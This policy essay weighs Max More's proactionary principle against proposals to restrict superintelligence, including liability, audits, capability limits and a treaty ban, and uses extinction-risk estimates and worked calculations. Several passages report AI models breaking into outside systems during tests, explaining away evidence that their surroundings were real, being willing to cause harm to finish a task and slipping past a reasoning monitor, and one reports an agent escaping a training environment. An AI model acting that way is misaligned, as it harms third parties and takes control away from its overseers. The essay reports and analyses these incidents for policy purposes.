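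Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, argued in Liron Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* that putting the burden on the developer is normal. Makers of drugs and aircraft have to satisfy independent experts before they can sell anything. He said that a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Such a threshold largely answers More's complaint that nobody can prove a technology safe, because the company has to show only that the risk is low enough. Tegmark also said, wrongly, that thalidomide had maimed over 100,000 American babies. The true number was 17, though the low figure is a point in the FDA's favour.

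Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that aviation regulators ask for many checkable statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and never for proof that the plane won't crash. Ball is right that nobody has a comparable list for a system that can do almost anything, but that is as much a problem for developers as for regulators. Without knowing which properties would make a superintelligence safe, nobody can say that the next model has them.

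Ball also doubted that legislators could define superintelligence without banning things people want. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have largely solved mathematics and sped up several sciences without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026 came well before that date, so a law that defined superintelligence by mathematical ability might already have stopped useful models. Tegmark would avoid the definition by listing the harms a developer must rule out, which is a better way to write the law but turns the ban into a licensing system.

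Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reads the ban as stopping only projects with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence, and leaving ordinary AI alone. He adds that the Statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view the ban would do almost no harm in the meantime. This should appeal to More, who doubts that current kinds of model will lead to superintelligence. But under his first component, the ban's supporters would still have to show that it does some good.

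### Whether loss of control is hypothetical

More told decision-makers to deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones. In 2008, an AI escaping its owners' control was a hypothetical threat. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

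One kind of loss of control is therefore known and proven. An AI can do damage that nobody intended, and its developer may learn of it only much later. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight, and an AI would probably need most of these to overthrow humanity. In one incident the model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. The incidents can also be checked against Hanson's list of eight conditions for a runaway AI, because he expected any real danger to produce near misses that met some of them. These incidents met about half. The models acted as agents, could do a wide range of tasks and in some cases took data that belonged to others,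 and a court might call the monitoring negligent. The unmet conditions are more frightening. Anthropic reports no sign that the models were improving themselves, had undergone a great change of values or were fighting their owners for control.

A permissive reader could see the episode as a success for learning by acting. The remedy was simple, since Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all of it. Later models also behaved better when Anthropic re-created the worst incident in a simulation. The model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

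Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A monitor designed to read the models' written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and changed its mind after a fuller investigation. People survived this warning easily, but the first warning from a far more capable system might come too late to be of use.

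However, More wrote the component for "choosing among measures to ameliorate unwanted side effects". A government with few inspectors that followed it would address break-ins before takeovers, but could still address takeovers. Some measures, such as isolating tests and monitoring agents, help with both.

### How probable the harm has to be

Nobody disputes that extinction is severe enough for More's proportionality test. The test discounts harms that people can adapt to, but nobody can adapt to extinction, so only its probability is left to argue about. Ball also objects that threatened industries would use any general AI regulator to block useful technology. The test's large discount for lost jobs would give an official who followed More a reason to turn them away.

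The most widely used estimates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Among 1,321 respondents, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large figures. An official who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since expected harm depends on the average. Before the Harvard event in the paper's title, the median answer there was around 50%, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not representative of other people.

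Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of doom from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Yoshua Bengio (20%), Yudkowsky (over 95%) and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%). It warns that many experts give no time frame and that they mean different things by doom. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting the odds of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Many people might survive such an outcome.

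In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 language models to the same survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence for the 10% figure, because the models were trained on much the same human writing and their answers may all reflect one body of opinion.

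More never said what probability counts as significant, but Tegmark's reactor rule offers a comparison. If an estimate *P* covers a century and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/100)

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Yearly risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with excellent records | 0.38% | 1 in 26,000 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 1 in 1,950 |
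| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 1 in 570 |
| Bengio | 20% | 1 in 450 |
| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Over 1 in 34 |

Tegmark described the limit on a reactor's meltdown risk as 1 in 10,000. The forecasters' estimate of extinction risk, which runs only to 2100, is within that limit. Every other estimate exceeds it, and a meltdown would kill far fewer people than extinction would.

The answer therefore depends largely on whose estimate a government uses. More's second component calls for disinterested experts and the "most well validated" forecasting methods. On a permissive reading, this favours the forecasters, who have a record of accuracy, over researchers who have a stake in the answer and no such record. But the forecasters earned their records on questions whose answers became known fairly soon, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Both sets of estimates are also several years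 old.

The cautious reading is more convincing. More asked for a significant probability, which is less than proof, and a 1-in-20 chance of everyone dying is significant in any ordinary sense. Even at 0.38%, the expected death toll is about 31 million. A critic who denies that the test is met has to show that the real probability is far lower still, or that opinions of this kind contain no information.

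Even when that test is met, any restriction must still be proportionate and narrow. A government worried about superintelligence could not use that danger to justify limits on a program that reads X-rays.

### What a restriction costs

More wanted technological risks treated on the same basis as natural ones. He usually meant this as a defence of technology, but it can also support restraint. If astronomers gave an asteroid a 5% chance of killing everyone, governments would probably try to divert it without waiting for proof. The comparison is imperfect because limiting AI could deprive people of benefits such as a cure for cancer, whereas diverting an asteroid would not.

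Deaths from disease and ageing count in full under the same component, so to be justified, a restriction has to lower the risk by roughly 0.7 percentage points for each year it delays a superintelligence that could end them. A large risk is therefore not enough to justify a restriction. If the risk were 20%, a rule that delayed superintelligence by a year and lowered the risk to 19.8% would not be justified, because the reduction would be only 0.2 points.

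Under More's component on being comprehensive, the harms of enforcing a limit also count. Ball thought that researchers could find out whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one. A ban would then have to exempt some approved group, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", which would have a monopoly. In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, a transhumanist writer warns that if governments outlaw the technology, "only outlaws will have it". A government would have to give some weight to both concerns, although the first assumes that the ban works and the second that it fails.

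Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, is more hopeful. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so in principle all states could agree to prohibit it (Browne, 2026). Enforcement would be much easier if governments believed this, because each would have its own reason to police the companies on its territory. But a government that expects to control the technology itself will not be persuaded.

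### A pause with a review date

More's last component requires a timely review of every decision. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for ending the ban but no date, and it does not say who would judge whether developers had met those conditions. A ban on those terms could stay in force for decades after the evidence stopped supporting it.

A pause with a fixed review fits More's components better. Governments could, for example, stop the largest training runs for a year and renew the pause only if its supporters showed again that its benefits outweighed its harms. The supporters would bear the burden of proof at each review, as More wanted.

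But the same component applies to permissions, and this may be its more important use for superintelligence. Browne writes that the chance to avoid extinction "will not be offered to us a second time". If he is right, nobody could correct a permission to build a superintelligence afterward, so the review has to come before each large step. Progress in AI is also uneven, and an annual review could easily come a few months after the step that mattered. Checkpoints based on what the models can do would be safer than dates alone, and would let developers continue as long as nothing alarming had appeared.

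### Liability alone

More's preferred remedy is to make companies pay for the harm they cause, and it easily passes his narrowness test because it forbids nothing. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the worst accident. Tegmark asked Ball whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct", and Ball conceded that common-law liability does not help in that case. Ball added that liability works badly for most very rare disasters, since a pandemic might do $100 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company long before the victims were paid.

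This is a notable concession from an opponent of the ban, and it shows a limit in More's text. A restriction must be as narrow as possible "consistent with being effective", and liability is not effective against extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can stop at liability, but More's wording permits stronger measures, without requiring them, for anyone who gives extinction a significant probability.

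Liability remains useful as a support for other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one blueprint for regulation, argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It criticizes the blueprint for stating this as a single principle without the workable standard a court would need.

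### Outside audits

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord had no deadlines until December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By 31 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

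The pledges are voluntary, so More's burden of proof does not apply to them. They also resemble his advice to use audits and disinterested experts, and they address a proven threat. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which happened in Anthropic's tests.

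The timetable offers little protection against extinction. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Also, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may not get a disinterested one. An audit makes a catastrophe less likely only if the auditor can recognise a dangerous model and somebody has to act on the finding. The first condition is hard to meet, given that Anthropic's tests missed a serious problem in its own models.

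Compulsory audits could meet the second condition, but their supporters would then have to justify them. They could probably do so, because the audits are clearly narrow and impose little burden. The remaining difficulty is government capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology expects a required assessment to be only as effective as the government body that runs it, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories to check, it thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

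### The capability limits proposed by Altman and Brockman

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as the reason both for building AI and for limiting it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory that wants to pass a threshold should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

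This divides the burden of proof. Developers are free to go ahead below the threshold, as More wants, but have to make the case for continuing once they reach it, as Yudkowsky wants. Under More's first component, supporters of a compulsory limit would have to justify where they set it before the burden passed to the developer. The plan also includes a review at the point where it is most useful.

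OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had already proposed basing limits partly on it. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

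(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives four successive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower score, down to a minimum of 1.

The measure is objective and simple, as More asked, but it has no direct connection with danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if one had far better tools or much more practice at acting alone. OpenAI's other suggestion seems better because it would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and people need at least that ability to notice trouble in time.

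The proposal is weak because, as Constantin notes, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little harsh, because a limit that loosens only after a developer has shown something is still a limit. But the criticism is fair to the text as published, because each company could decide for itself what it had shown.

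Competition makes a purely voluntary version hard to sustain. By its own account, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when one of its agents had escaped from a training environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. It therefore wants shared rules, and asks governments in a separate policy paper to set common "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. More would suspect the motives of leading companies that ask for rules in their own market. A threshold high enough to affect only the largest laboratories would reduce that worry, since newcomers would not reach it for some time.

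### A global ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty for the strongest of the four measures. It says that stopping the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on such a treaty, the speaker cites agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on CFCs as partial precedents. The speaker acknowledges that a treaty on AI would not be routine and that these precedents show only that people have done similar things before.

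A calculation with invented effects shows what would have to be true for each measure to be the best choice. Let *r* be the risk of extinction without any measure, *e* the share of that risk the measure removes, *d* the share of people who die during the delay, and *c* the chance that enforcement ends in a permanent tyranny, counted as a total loss. The share of people now alive who reach a safe superintelligence is then

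(1 − *r* × (1 − *e*)) × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*)

Suppose liability removes 5% of the risk without delay, and audits remove 10% with a one-month delay. Suppose also that capability limits remove 40% with a one-year delay and a 0.5% chance of tyranny, and that a ten-year ban removes 80% with a 5% chance of tyranny.

| Measure | Risk 0.38% | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
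| Liability alone | 99.6% | 95.3% | 81.0% | 9.8% |
| Outside audits | 99.6% | 95.4% | 81.9% | 14.5% |
| Capability limits | 98.5% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 42.5% |
| Ten-year ban | 88.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 71.3% |

On these assumptions, the forecasters should be content with liability, the median researcher and Bengio should prefer capability limits, and Yudkowsky should prefer a ban. At a risk of 5%, the ban does badly mainly because more than 7% of people would die while it lasted. Even without the danger of tyranny, only about 92% of people would survive. At a risk of 20%, the ban does worse than the limits only because of the danger of tyranny. Without that danger, 89% of people would survive under the ban, more than under the limits.

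The effects of each measure matter as much as the level of risk. If laboratories ignored the capability limits, and the limits removed 5% of the risk instead of 40%, the limits would be worse than liability at every risk in the table and slightly worse than doing nothing at a risk of 20%. The calculations also leave out future generations. Someone who cared only about the survival of the species would disregard the deaths from delay, but would still choose the limits at a risk of 5%, because they give a 96.5% chance of a good outcome and the ban gives 94%.

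A ban could come closer to More's terms if it covered only the largest training runs, specified what evidence would end it, and required a new vote for each renewal. These changes would not make it acceptable to someone who puts the risk at 0.38%, but they might for someone who puts it at 20%, if the treaty were also less dangerous to enforce.
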